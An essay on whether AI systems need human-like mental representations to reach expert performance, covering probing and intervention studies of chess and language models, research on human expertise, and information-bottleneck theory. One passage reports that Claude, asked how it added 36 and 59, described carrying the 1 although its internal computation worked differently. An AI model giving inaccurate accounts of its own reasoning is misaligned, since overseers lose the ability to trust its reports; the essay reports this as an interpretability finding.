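# Must advanced AI systems develop human-like mental representations to reach expert-level performance?

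## What would count as a human-like representation in a machine?

Research on human expertise suggests that experts do well because they have learned which few features of a situation matter. Machine learning systems also learn from examples what to attend to. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about how similar the resulting representations are, and about whether a machine needs human-like ones to perform as well as an expert. In 2017 Kaj Sotala argued in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the representations would overlap at least partly, and he used this to reason about superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The answer depends largely on what "human-like" means, since a system can resemble people in one respect and differ from them in another.

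### A chess position in a mind and in a network

In some chess positions, a player can give check with a knight on a square where a pawn will capture it, then deliver checkmate on the next move. A strong player sees that sacrificing the knight will trap the king, while a beginner may see only a lost knight. The strong player's idea of the trapped king, the expected capture and the mating square is a mental representation, a structure in a person's mind that stands for something and guides perception, memory or action. According to Sotala, who draws on the psychology of expertise, such structures let experts know what to expect, recognize which goals fit the situation and simulate what would happen next.

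Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million online chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Nobody gave the models the rules or showed them a board. Each model turns every character into a list of 512 numbers. Each layer combines the lists for the characters so far, using weights adjusted in training, and passes new lists to the next layer. The list from the last layer (the 16th in the larger model) determines how probable each possible next character is. The pattern of activity at any layer is an internal representation because it carries information about the input. A fact such as "there is a pawn on c2" corresponds to a pattern across the 512 numbers, and Karvonen found that these patterns together give a nearly complete picture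 of the board.

### Four senses of "human-like"

A machine may use the same *cues* as people, meaning the observable features that help to predict an outcome or choose an action. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses pictures that combine a cat's outline with the texture of elephant skin. People answer "cat", while many image-recognition networks answer "elephant". In ordinary photographs the outline and texture belong to the same animal, so people and networks give the same answer and the difference in cues stays hidden. A network that relies on texture is using a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change.

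A machine may also contain the same *concepts*, reusable units of knowledge that apply to many situations, such as "king safety" in chess. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) measured which human chess concepts, including king safety and threats, each layer favours in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. A machine can still encode a shared concept in an unfamiliar way. Most people who play Othello picture black and white discs. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that a language model trained on Othello games alternates between the two sides, and that its internal board is most naturally described relative to the player whose turn it is, with each square labelled as mine, yours or empty.

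A machine's representation might also count as human-like if it arranges things by the same *similarities* that people do. Most people think of the months as a ring, with December next to January. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, also represents them as a ring.

The most demanding sense requires a machine to compute the answer by the same *steps* as a person. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama works out which month is six months after August. Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places round its ring of months. The same 28 artificial neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

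Plenty of people probably turn August into 8, as Llama does, though *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that readers would count through the months or picture a circle. That piece is a plain-language account of the study from Goodfire, the company where much of the team works. Llama's way of adding is stranger. It holds each number as a set of positions on several circles, which track the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. It adds on every circle at once. For 6 and 8, the remainders are 0 after division by 2, 4 after division by 5 and 4 after division by 10, and all the circles together represent 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found a related method in three language models, which in effect rotate numbers like the hand of a clock. Llama was right on 98.0 percent of sums of two numbers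 below 100.

A model's explanation of how it works is no substitute for examining its internals. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another determined the last digit. When asked for its method, Claude instead described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do. Chess shows a similar difference between a model's concepts and the steps it follows. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found recognisable tactical considerations inside the chess network Leela, which works on them in parallel.

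### How researchers look inside

Cues are the easiest of the four to test from outside: put two of them in conflict, as in the cat with elephant skin, and see which one decides the answer. Concepts usually call for a *linear probe*, a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen concept off a network's internal activity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method, which became a standard one in research on language models. Its general form is

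ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of numbers at some layer, W and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. For each square of the chessboard, Karvonen's probe computes 13 weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one for every possible content (empty, or six kinds of piece in two colours). The largest sum is the probe's answer. Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games that the model had not met in training and checked them on 10,000 more. The best probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6 percent of the time. On a network of the same design with random weights the figure was about 75 percent, so what the model had learned accounts for the gap and not for the whole score.

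Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself from partial information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to almost any explanation a researcher has in mind. As a safeguard, researchers can train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe. A probe can also miss a representation that is there. The first team to study the Othello model looked for black and white discs with linear probes and did not find them, but a later team found the board with linear probes by looking for "mine" and "yours".

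A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may never use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from these models about as well as from models trained on mixed sentences. For one probe design, accuracy was 82.8 percent against 82.9 percent, where guessing gives 50. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the models started. In a further comparison, replacing those vectors with random ones cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent.

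To test for similarity structure, researchers measure how close together a network places each pair of items, do the same for people's judgements or for another network, and score the agreement between the two sets of distances using one of several formulas. The result is again a correlation, which does not show that the network uses the structure. In Llama, for example, the ring of months is easy to find at the word "August". But where the model adds six to August, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a ring, and one for the answer appeared only several layers later, after the addition was over. Researchers who looked only for the ring would have wrongly concluded that the model calculates months in a human-like way.

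To show that a model uses a representation, researchers need an *intervention*: they change the representation, leave the input alone and watch the output. Karvonen picked a piece that the chess model was about to move and subtracted that piece's pattern from the 512 numbers. The written record of the game still implied that the piece was there. If the model used an internal board to choose its moves, its new moves should be legal on a board without the piece. The change raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on that board from 40.5 percent to 92.0 percent. Anthropic's researchers made a similar change to Claude. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When they swapped its internal concept of Texas for that of California, it answered "Sacramento".

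Interventions can also establish the steps in a model's computation. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the relevant internal state from the sum 6 + 8 into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". A state from "six months after August", placed in an arithmetic problem, tended to produce 14. It sometimes produced 114, which nobody has fully explained, but never the name of a month.

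This evidence is stronger than evidence from a probe, but it has weaknesses. If researchers erase a concept and the behaviour stays the same, the network may hold a second copy, as Barez and colleagues point out. If the behaviour changes, the erasure may have damaged something else. When Karvonen deleted one pawn, the model's representation of the other pawns became fainter. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in a model's hidden states, uses six different interventions because an effect that appears under only one may be a side effect of that intervention. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly treats readability and use as separate pieces of evidence about what the Othello model has learned.

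### Expert level, and fair tests of it

Sotala treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions best further one's goals. Expert-level performance, then, is predicting this at least as well as skilled human practitioners do on the tasks of their field. Because most cases in any field are ordinary, a system may have a high average score and still fail in rare situations that a human expert would handle.

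Leela's policy network, which proposes moves before the engine searches through variations, plays strong chess on its own. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that each of its layers would have chosen in tactical puzzles. Using the same selection rules for both groups, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was different. In the second group, 45.6 percent of the puzzles led to checkmate. The late layers are biased towards safe moves, which is usually sensible, but in these puzzles the bias overrode a winning sacrifice. When the researchers counteracted this bias, the network recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. The full engine also searches ahead, so these figures describe the policy network and not Leela's tournament play.

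Anyone judging by the moves alone would conclude that the network could not find those mates. Firestone's paper is about this kind of error. It borrows from linguistics the distinction between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does. Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that infants who drop their toys know about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. Firestone argues that comparisons of people with machines need the same distinction, and that a fair one must first equalise the limits under which each side works, or at least allow for them.

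A fair comparison between people and machines sometimes requires giving the machine human limits. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a network label a cat as a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, fooling them took larger changes, which made the cat look doglike to people as well. In other cases, people have to work within the machine's limits. Networks label certain noise patterns "crossword puzzle", but they can only use labels from a fixed list. Given such a list, people tended to choose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Sometimes people and machines need different test images. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when they abruptly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually on patches selected for people, but they also failed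 abruptly when tested on patches selected for networks. People and networks still rely on different cues in this task, even though their recognition fails in the same way.

This reasoning could excuse any failure. Firestone replies that a difference that survives a fair test deserves more confidence. His example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best of nine image-recognition networks stayed near chance after a million. That result, from 2018, concerns one family of networks and is weak evidence about the AI systems of 2026.

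### Three claims that need different evidence

The idea that advanced AI will represent the world as experts do can mean any of three things.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A system cannot reach expert level without human-like representations | One expert-level system that lacks them |
| Tendency | Systems that reach expert level usually develop at least some human-like representations | A broad range of expert-level systems, most of which lack them |
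| Sufficiency | Human-like representations, given machine speed and memory, would be enough for superhuman performance | A system that has all of these and still does no better than people |

A single superhuman system with thoroughly alien representations would refute the claim that human-like representations are necessary for expert-level performance, but not the claims that AI systems tend to develop them or that they are sufficient. Sotala's argument relies on the latter two claims, which sound weaker. He expects "at least a subset" of an AI system's models to resemble those of experts, and allows that it may have others quite unlike them. He also sets out to show that "roughly human-like models would already be enough to enable superhuman capability".

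A single expert-level system without human-like representations would refute the claim that they are necessary, but it is hard to prove that a system lacks them. A probe that fails to find them does not prove they are absent. Better evidence would be an expert-level system whose answers stay the same when experimenters alter the cues human experts rely on, and change when they alter something those experts ignore. A counterexample may also apply to only some of the four senses of "human-like". For example, a system that adds by rotating circles is evidence against the need for the "same steps" but doesn't bear on the need for the "same concepts".

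The tendency claim has the opposite weakness. "At least some" is so easy to satisfy that a chess program that only records the positions of the pieces might qualify. The claim has content only if it specifies which representations a system should share with experts and requires a closer match than an untrained network or a weaker system would show. The sufficiency claim is most likely to fail in fields with low domain validity, where the available cues have no stable relation to later outcomes. In those fields, good representations may help a fast machine little more than they help a person.

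## What do human experts learn to notice, and how few cues do they use?

Much of what psychologists believe about expert perception began with studies of chess players. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that in the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found few differences in how masters and weaker players think about a position. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and did not look noticeably further ahead. But they thought of good moves early, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

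### What a chess master sees in five seconds

De Groot found a clearer difference between stronger and weaker players when he tested their memory. He showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and players below master level did much worse. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the masters seemed to lose their advantage. Their general memory was ordinary, so something about real positions must have helped them.

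Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After one look at a middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed 16 pieces correctly on average, the club player eight and the beginner four. On random boards all three did worse than the beginner did on real ones. The master's 16 fell short of de Groot's results, probably because some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he could not get the "sense" of these. On nine new positions with no exchange under way, he scored 81 percent, against 49 for the club player and 33 for the beginner. The master recognised four of the nine from games he knew, but remembered those hardly better than the rest.

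Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must hold them in groups of four or five. Such a group is a *chunk*, a familiar pattern stored in long-term memory that a person can treat as one item. Chase and Simon suggested that short-term memory holds just a label for each chunk, which gives quick access to the pieces. To find where one chunk ends and the next begins, they filmed the players copying positions that stayed in view. Players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance, and usually took longer when they had to look back. They therefore treated a pause of two seconds or more in the memory test as a boundary between chunks. Later experiments with different equipment supported that choice.

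Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, as Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. A master sees only a handful of patterns in any one position, but has to have learned tens of thousands to see them. The patterns also seem to be quite specific. Recall gets worse when experimenters mirror a position, which suggests that each pattern records particular pieces on particular squares.

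Chunks turned out to be larger and fewer than Chase and Simon thought. When players rebuilt positions on a computer display, masters usually needed no more than three chunks, some with as many as 15 pieces. Simon and the psychologist Fernand Gobet had by then extended the theory to allow for units of this size, which they called *templates*. A template covers a common type of position, with a fixed core of pieces and open slots that the player fills with whatever varies from game to game.

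The well-known result about random boards also needed correcting, because stronger players do remember them slightly better. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, in which the beginner recalled three pieces and the master two. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect such a small advantage. With each extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, players recalled about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one. Chunks can explain the advantage on random boards too, since someone who knows more patterns will find more of them by accident. In Gobet and Simon's simulations, a program's recall of random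 positions improved as it learned more chunks from real games.

To explain how remembering positions could help a player choose moves, Chase and Simon proposed that a familiar chunk brings plausible moves to mind, which the player then checks by looking ahead.

### How a fire commander decides

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters in the 1980s, found something similar outside the laboratory. Commanders at a fire have no time to list and compare their options. They usually came up with only one, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two.

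Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*. It starts when an expert recognises a situation as typical, such as a typical garage fire. According to Sotala's summary of Klein's book, the expert then knows which goals make sense, which cues deserve attention, what should happen next and how people usually respond. The expert imagines carrying out a usual response and acts on it if it seems to work. If the imagined attempt runs into trouble, the expert adjusts the plan, or moves on to the next most plausible one if the plan can't be fixed. The expert stops searching at the first workable plan, and so may never consider a better one. Researchers have since found the same pattern among military commanders, system designers and managers of offshore oil installations.

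Expectations matter most in one of Klein's cases. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to fight what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, with little effect. The room was much hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, but strangely quiet for a fire that hot. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor where they had been standing collapsed as soon as they left. The main fire was in a basement that the lieutenant had not known about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

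Those few cues were enough for the lieutenant to decide to leave, though not enough for a diagnosis. The number of cues a person needs depends on what they have to decide. But the lieutenant named the cues only in a later interview, and people are often poor at explaining their own judgements, so nobody can be sure these were the cues he acted on.

Kahneman and Klein describe a study of neonatal intensive care nurses that provides better evidence. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did, but at first could not say how. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew up a list of cues from their answers. Some of the cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings held up with nurses at a second hospital, and a training programme based on the findings now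 teaches new nurses the signs.

We can't tell from either case how often such judgements are right. Chess players have ratings, but researchers in Klein's field mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, Collins (2019) calls Klein's book important but wonders how good the decisions it describes were.

### Practice and feedback

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson spent much of his career studying how people acquire mental representations, and his model case was the music student. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, describe three kinds of representation that the student needs: how the piece should sound, how to produce that sound on the instrument, and how the latest attempt sounded. The student listens for differences between the attempt and the intended sound, works on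 them and tries again. Once a week a teacher checks the result, points out differences the student has missed and sets new goals. Ericsson called this *deliberate practice* and distinguished it from simply playing a lot.

Training of this kind can have very large effects. In one of Ericsson's early experiments, a college student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and improved from recalling about seven digits to recalling 79. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald criticise Ericsson's theory in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020), but they accept this result and agree that nobody becomes an expert without training.

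Ericsson describes experts somewhat differently from Klein. In everyday skills, people practise until they can act with little effort, and then stop improving. In Ericsson's view, experts resist this and keep refining their mental representations to gain more control. They can report their thoughts as they plan when asked to think aloud, whereas Klein's firefighters and nurses often could not say what had guided them. If Ericsson is right, becoming an expert can mean noticing more detail as well as learning what to ignore.

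### Counting the cues

Klein's research suggests that experts can act on few cues. It does not establish that they use the *minimal cue set*, the smallest group of cues enough to make the right decision in a given task. Sotala nevertheless bases his argument about AI on the premise that they do.

To count cues, researchers usually give an expert many cases described by the same features, record the judgements and fit an equation to them:

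Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

Here Y is the expert's judgement, each X is a cue, each b is the weight of that cue, and e is the part of the judgement the equation doesn't explain. Many researchers count a cue as one the expert uses if its weight differs from zero by more than chance would easily produce.

In 1978 Phelps and Shanteau used a test of this kind with seven expert livestock judges, who rated the breeding quality of young female pigs. In one experiment each judge rated 128 written descriptions in which 11 features varied independently. In another, each judge rated eight photographs twice. According to the test, the judges used an average of 10.1 features with the descriptions and 0.9 with the photographs. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to features being correlated in real animals, so that one feature carries much of the information in the others.

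*A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) offers a more mundane explanation. The experiment with photographs produced only 16 judgements per person, too few for the test to detect most cues. Many features were in fact more strongly related to the judgements in that experiment than in the larger one. Beckstead shows how easily a test can miss a cue with a textbook example of six cues and 30 cases. One of the cues just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a study of that size would detect a cue of that strength only about 42 percent of the time.

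The same weakness affects research on doctors. In a study of 26 psychiatrists, who decided whether to prescribe a drug based on eight symptoms, the average number of cues was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0, depending on how strict a threshold the researchers applied. Another study gave 20 prescribing decisions to 40 doctors and four experts on medical guidelines. The doctors had between zero and five significant cues each, and the guideline experts averaged 1.25. These counts are closer to minimums, because a cue that passes the test is probably in use but one that fails may be too. They therefore support the idea that experts need little information less strongly than they seem to. People also tend to say they use more cues than the equations detect. Researchers have usually taken this as a sign of poor self-knowledge, though some of the difference may come from the test.

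Phelps and Shanteau's explanation may still be partly right, and it casts doubt on the idea of a single minimal cue set. When cues overlap, several different small sets can support the same decision, so two excellent judges may rely on different ones.

A few cues can be enough for a good decision. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study simple rules such as *take-the-best*, a way to judge which of two options scores higher on some measure. The rule checks cues from most to least predictive and stops at the first one that separates the options. In computer simulations of 19 environments, it did well against more elaborate methods, even when it had learned from very small samples. Dhami and Harries fitted a simple rule from the same family to 100 medical decisions. It used an average of 1.22 cues, compared with 3.13 for an equation. But Beckstead points out that they counted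 cues differently for the rule and the equation. A rule that reproduces a doctor's decisions also may not be the one the doctor follows.

### Formulas against experts

We can test whether experts use the right cues, and use them well, by comparing their predictions with what happens. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, and they were more accurate in almost every case. Robyn Dawes later showed that even formulas giving every cue the same weight can predict better than experts.

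The largest comparison that Kahneman and Klein cite is a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better than experts in 63 studies, experts did better in eight, and there was no difference in the other 65. Formulas did much better at tasks that included diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

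An expert who is less accurate than a formula on new cases, despite having at least as much information, cannot have been making the best use of the cues. The expert may have chosen the wrong cues, weighted them wrongly, or applied them inconsistently from case to case. In 1970, Goldberg separated these possibilities by asking 29 clinicians to judge from the 11 scales of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses, and then compared the clinicians with their equations on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they modelled. Each equation contained only the clinician's own cues and weights. Its only advantage was that it applied them the same way every time, whereas people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. The clinicians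 had learned something useful about which scales mattered, but they applied it inconsistently.

Other experts choose the wrong cues to begin with. Meehl blamed clinicians for ignoring how common an outcome was in general when they discussed an individual case. According to Michael Lewis's *Moneyball*, baseball scouts had every opportunity to learn but often overlooked important variables and let a player's appearance sway them.

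Defenders of intuition reply that these contests favour the formula. A formula requires someone who knows which variables to include, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. These are mostly lacking in a burning house. Someone also had to notice the nurses' signs of infection before they could go into a formula. Good doctors also realise when a case fits no familiar category and needs a fresh search for the diagnosis. Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, accepts part of this defence. He and Klein write that people do worse than formulas where the available cues are weak, and that no study of this type has found clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used.

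This is a good reason to rely on experts when nobody can build a formula, and to have them help build one when it is possible. It is much weaker evidence that their use of cues is optimal. Weak cues still carry information, and a formula uses more of it than experts do. Kahneman and Klein add that formulas also outperform experts in highly predictable tasks, because human attention occasionally lapses.

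### Where expertise can develop

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, thought that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists preferred static subjects such as physics. Shanteau reviewed the evidence by profession:

| Experts perform well | Well in some tasks, poorly in others | Experts perform poorly |
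|---|---|---|
| Chess masters | Physicians | Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists |
| Physicists, mathematicians, astronomers | Nurses | Stockbrokers |
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Auditors | Court judges |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | | Personnel selectors, college admissions officers |
| Test pilots, photo interpreters | | Intelligence analysts |

Feedback explains much of this pattern. Weather forecasters, whom Sotala lists among the good performers, repeatedly make the same kind of prediction and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts face a new kind of problem each time and may never learn the answer.

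Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together, but they mostly agreed. Both accept a definition by Herbert Simon, Chase's co-author: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." It follows that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relations between identifiable cues and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those relations, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers since the 1990s.

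An environment can have high validity and still involve a lot of luck. A poker player can lose with the best possible bet, but good bets win more often in the long run and players can learn to recognise them. Share prices have low validity, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-range political forecasts also fail the first condition, according to Kahneman and Klein. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than newspaper readers did. Sotala notes that events up to about a year away are reasonably predictable, so the validity of political forecasting depends on how far ahead one looks.

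Experts can get plenty of feedback and still learn the wrong lesson from it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

The two conditions apply to tasks more than to whole professions, which is why physicians, nurses and auditors are in the middle column. Auditors may be reliable when judging hard data such as unpaid invoices, but much less reliable when judging signs of fraud. Forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein consider the validity of medicine as a whole fairly high, yet many of the tasks in which formulas beat experts are medical.

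Experts cannot easily sense when they have gone beyond their area of skill. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. A feeling of recognition is therefore poor evidence that someone has found the cues that matter.

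### What predictability does to practice

If practice works by teaching people stable cues, it should matter more in predictable activities. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) tested this in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* with 88 studies and 11,135 participants. In highly predictable activities, such as running, the correlation between hours of practice and performance was 0.49. The square of this correlation, 24 percent, is the share of the differences in performance associated with differences in practice. The share was 12 percent for moderately predictable activities, such as fencing, and 4 percent for unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

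In 2018 Macnamara and her co-authors published a corrigendum that raised the overall share of differences in performance that practice accounts for from 12 to 14 percent. Hambrick and colleagues give the corrected figures for each field as 24 percent in games, 23 percent in music and 20 percent in sports, but only 5 percent in education and 1 percent in the professions. These are all close to the original figures. The 24, 12 and 4 percent for levels of predictability date from 2014, before the correction.

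Ericsson rejected the approach because many of the studies counted activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their criteria and estimated that practice explains 29 percent of the variation in performance, or 61 percent after correcting for unreliable measurements. Hambrick and colleagues answer that Ericsson's definition had shifted over the years, and that he now excluded studies he had once cited as support, including some of his own. The dispute is mostly about whether talent matters. By all of these estimates, practice helps, but hours alone leave much of the difference between people unexplained. In one sample of chess players, the practice that people reported needing to become a master ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

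The comparison between predictable and unpredictable activities is more relevant to cues than the totals are, and the difference is in the direction Kahneman and Klein would expect. But the evidence is indirect, because hours of practice don't show which cues a person has learned. The low figure for professions also rests on only seven results from 321 people. The estimates also varied with how practice was measured. Practice explained 20 percent of the differences in performance when people recalled it in interviews, but 5 percent when they or a computer kept a log.

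The best evidence that experts represent situations compactly comes from chess, and research on firefighters and nurses supports the same conclusion. The evidence that experts have found the smallest sufficient set of cues is much weaker. Nobody has a dependable way to count the cues, and simple formulas have often done better than experts with the same information. Experts probably learn a set of cues that works well enough given the limits of human memory, the limited number of cases they see and the feedback their job provides.

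## Why expect a learning machine to settle on the same cues?

Sotala argues that experts and machines face the same problem, so their solutions will partly overlap even without engineers copying the experts.

### The argument, premise by premise

His first premise is that no system can work out every possibility. A table with the right answer for every combination of just 100 yes-or-no cues would need about 10³⁰ entries. Anything that acts intelligently therefore has to exploit regularities in the world, as machine learning systems do when they build models from data.

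The second premise, which Sotala takes from Klein, is that human experts learn to identify the smallest set of cues that tells them how to act, and so choose correctly with the least thought. Nobody has shown, however, that experts use the fewest cues possible.

The third premise extends the argument from people to machines. Sotala sees "no advantage in using more data than necessary for making the correct decision". On this view, if a few cues are enough to make the right decision, an AI would waste effort by using others, even though it could use more data than a person, build larger models and find features that people have missed.

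The fourth premise is that machines can find these cues for themselves. In older machine learning, engineers chose which features of the data a program should use. Networks with many layers learn useful features during training, which researchers call *representation learning*. Sotala adds a parallel from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards to estimate how valuable situations are and then acts to bring about the valuable ones, much as a diver learns how a good dive feels and tries to feel it again.

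Sotala concludes that at least a subset of an AI's models will probably resemble expert representations. He describes a narrow resemblance, in which both contain the fewest features that allow quick and correct decisions in a given context and for a given goal. But two models could be equally small and have no feature in common. It follows from his argument that people and machines will use the *same* cues only if each task has just one smallest sufficient set of features, a premise Sotala does not state.

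In a 2016 draft, Sotala wrote that there was a "strong reason to expect" AI systems to develop roughly human-like mental representations. In the revised version, he limits the prediction to a subset. He describes the models of existing systems as much more limited than people's, and he expects future systems to differ from people too, because engineers design them to run efficiently on computers rather than to imitate biology. He now reserves the term "mental representations" for humans and calls the machine equivalent "models".

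He sets aside models that would be better than human ones and suited to handling more data at a time. He considers them speculative, and his case does not need them because it rests mainly on the sufficiency claim. He assumes that superintelligence will depend at least partly on human-like models, and defends this assumption by saying that nobody has offered a serious alternative account of expertise.

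### The smallest summary that keeps the answer

Statisticians have an exact version of "no more than necessary". Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out how biased it is. The order of the heads and tails makes no difference, so the number of heads is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about the question. The full record of tosses is sufficient too, but longer than it needs to be. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic, as the number of heads can be counted from the full record. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) expresses the search for one as

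minimise I(X;T) subject to I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

where X is the input, Y is what one wants to know and T is the summary. The symbol I stands for *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The condition requires T to keep everything that X reveals about Y, and the minimisation removes as much of the rest as possible.

Exact solutions of this kind exist only for special families of probability distributions, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, point out. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, had already proposed a compromise that applies more widely. It looks for the rule p(t|x), the probability of giving input x the summary t, that minimises

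L = I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the input, which should be small, and the second is the number it keeps about the answer, which should be large. The number β sets how much each bit about the answer counts. When β is zero, only brevity matters, so every input gets the same summary. As β grows, the best summary becomes more detailed.

Tishby and his co-authors give the example of speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words, but it loses the sound of the voice, so it would be a poor summary for someone who wanted to know who was speaking. Sotala's phrase "for a given goal" therefore matters, because two systems that receive the same input but have different goals should keep different information.

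*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, explains that a summary T of an input X never contains more information about the answer Y than X does (I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)). Discarding part of the input helps only if keeping it has some drawback, such as using memory or time or raising the risk of learning a false pattern from too few examples. These drawbacks differ between brains and computers.

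### Do deep networks compress?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that deep networks learn in two phases. The layers first gain information about both the input and the answer, then lose information about the input. They thought the second phase explained why trained networks do well on new examples. If this were true of networks generally, it would support Sotala's fourth premise.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) repeated the original experiment, using a small network that sorted 4,096 possible inputs into two classes, and found the same compression phase. The researchers then changed the activation function, the formula that turns an artificial neuron's total input into its output. In the original network, the output levelled off at −1 and 1, so as the weights grew, many different inputs produced outputs near one of those limits and became hard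 to tell apart. With a more common function that has no upper limit, the layers never compressed. The researchers also found that some networks did well on new examples without compressing, while others did not do well even though they compressed.

Part of the trouble is how the information is measured. The neurons take continuous values, which without added noise usually hold an infinite amount of information about the input. Researchers get a finite number by sorting the values into bins, but the network doesn't use these bins, and different bins give different results.

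One of Saxe and colleagues' experiments does support Sotala. They built inputs in which only some parts mattered for the task. During training, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant parts, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

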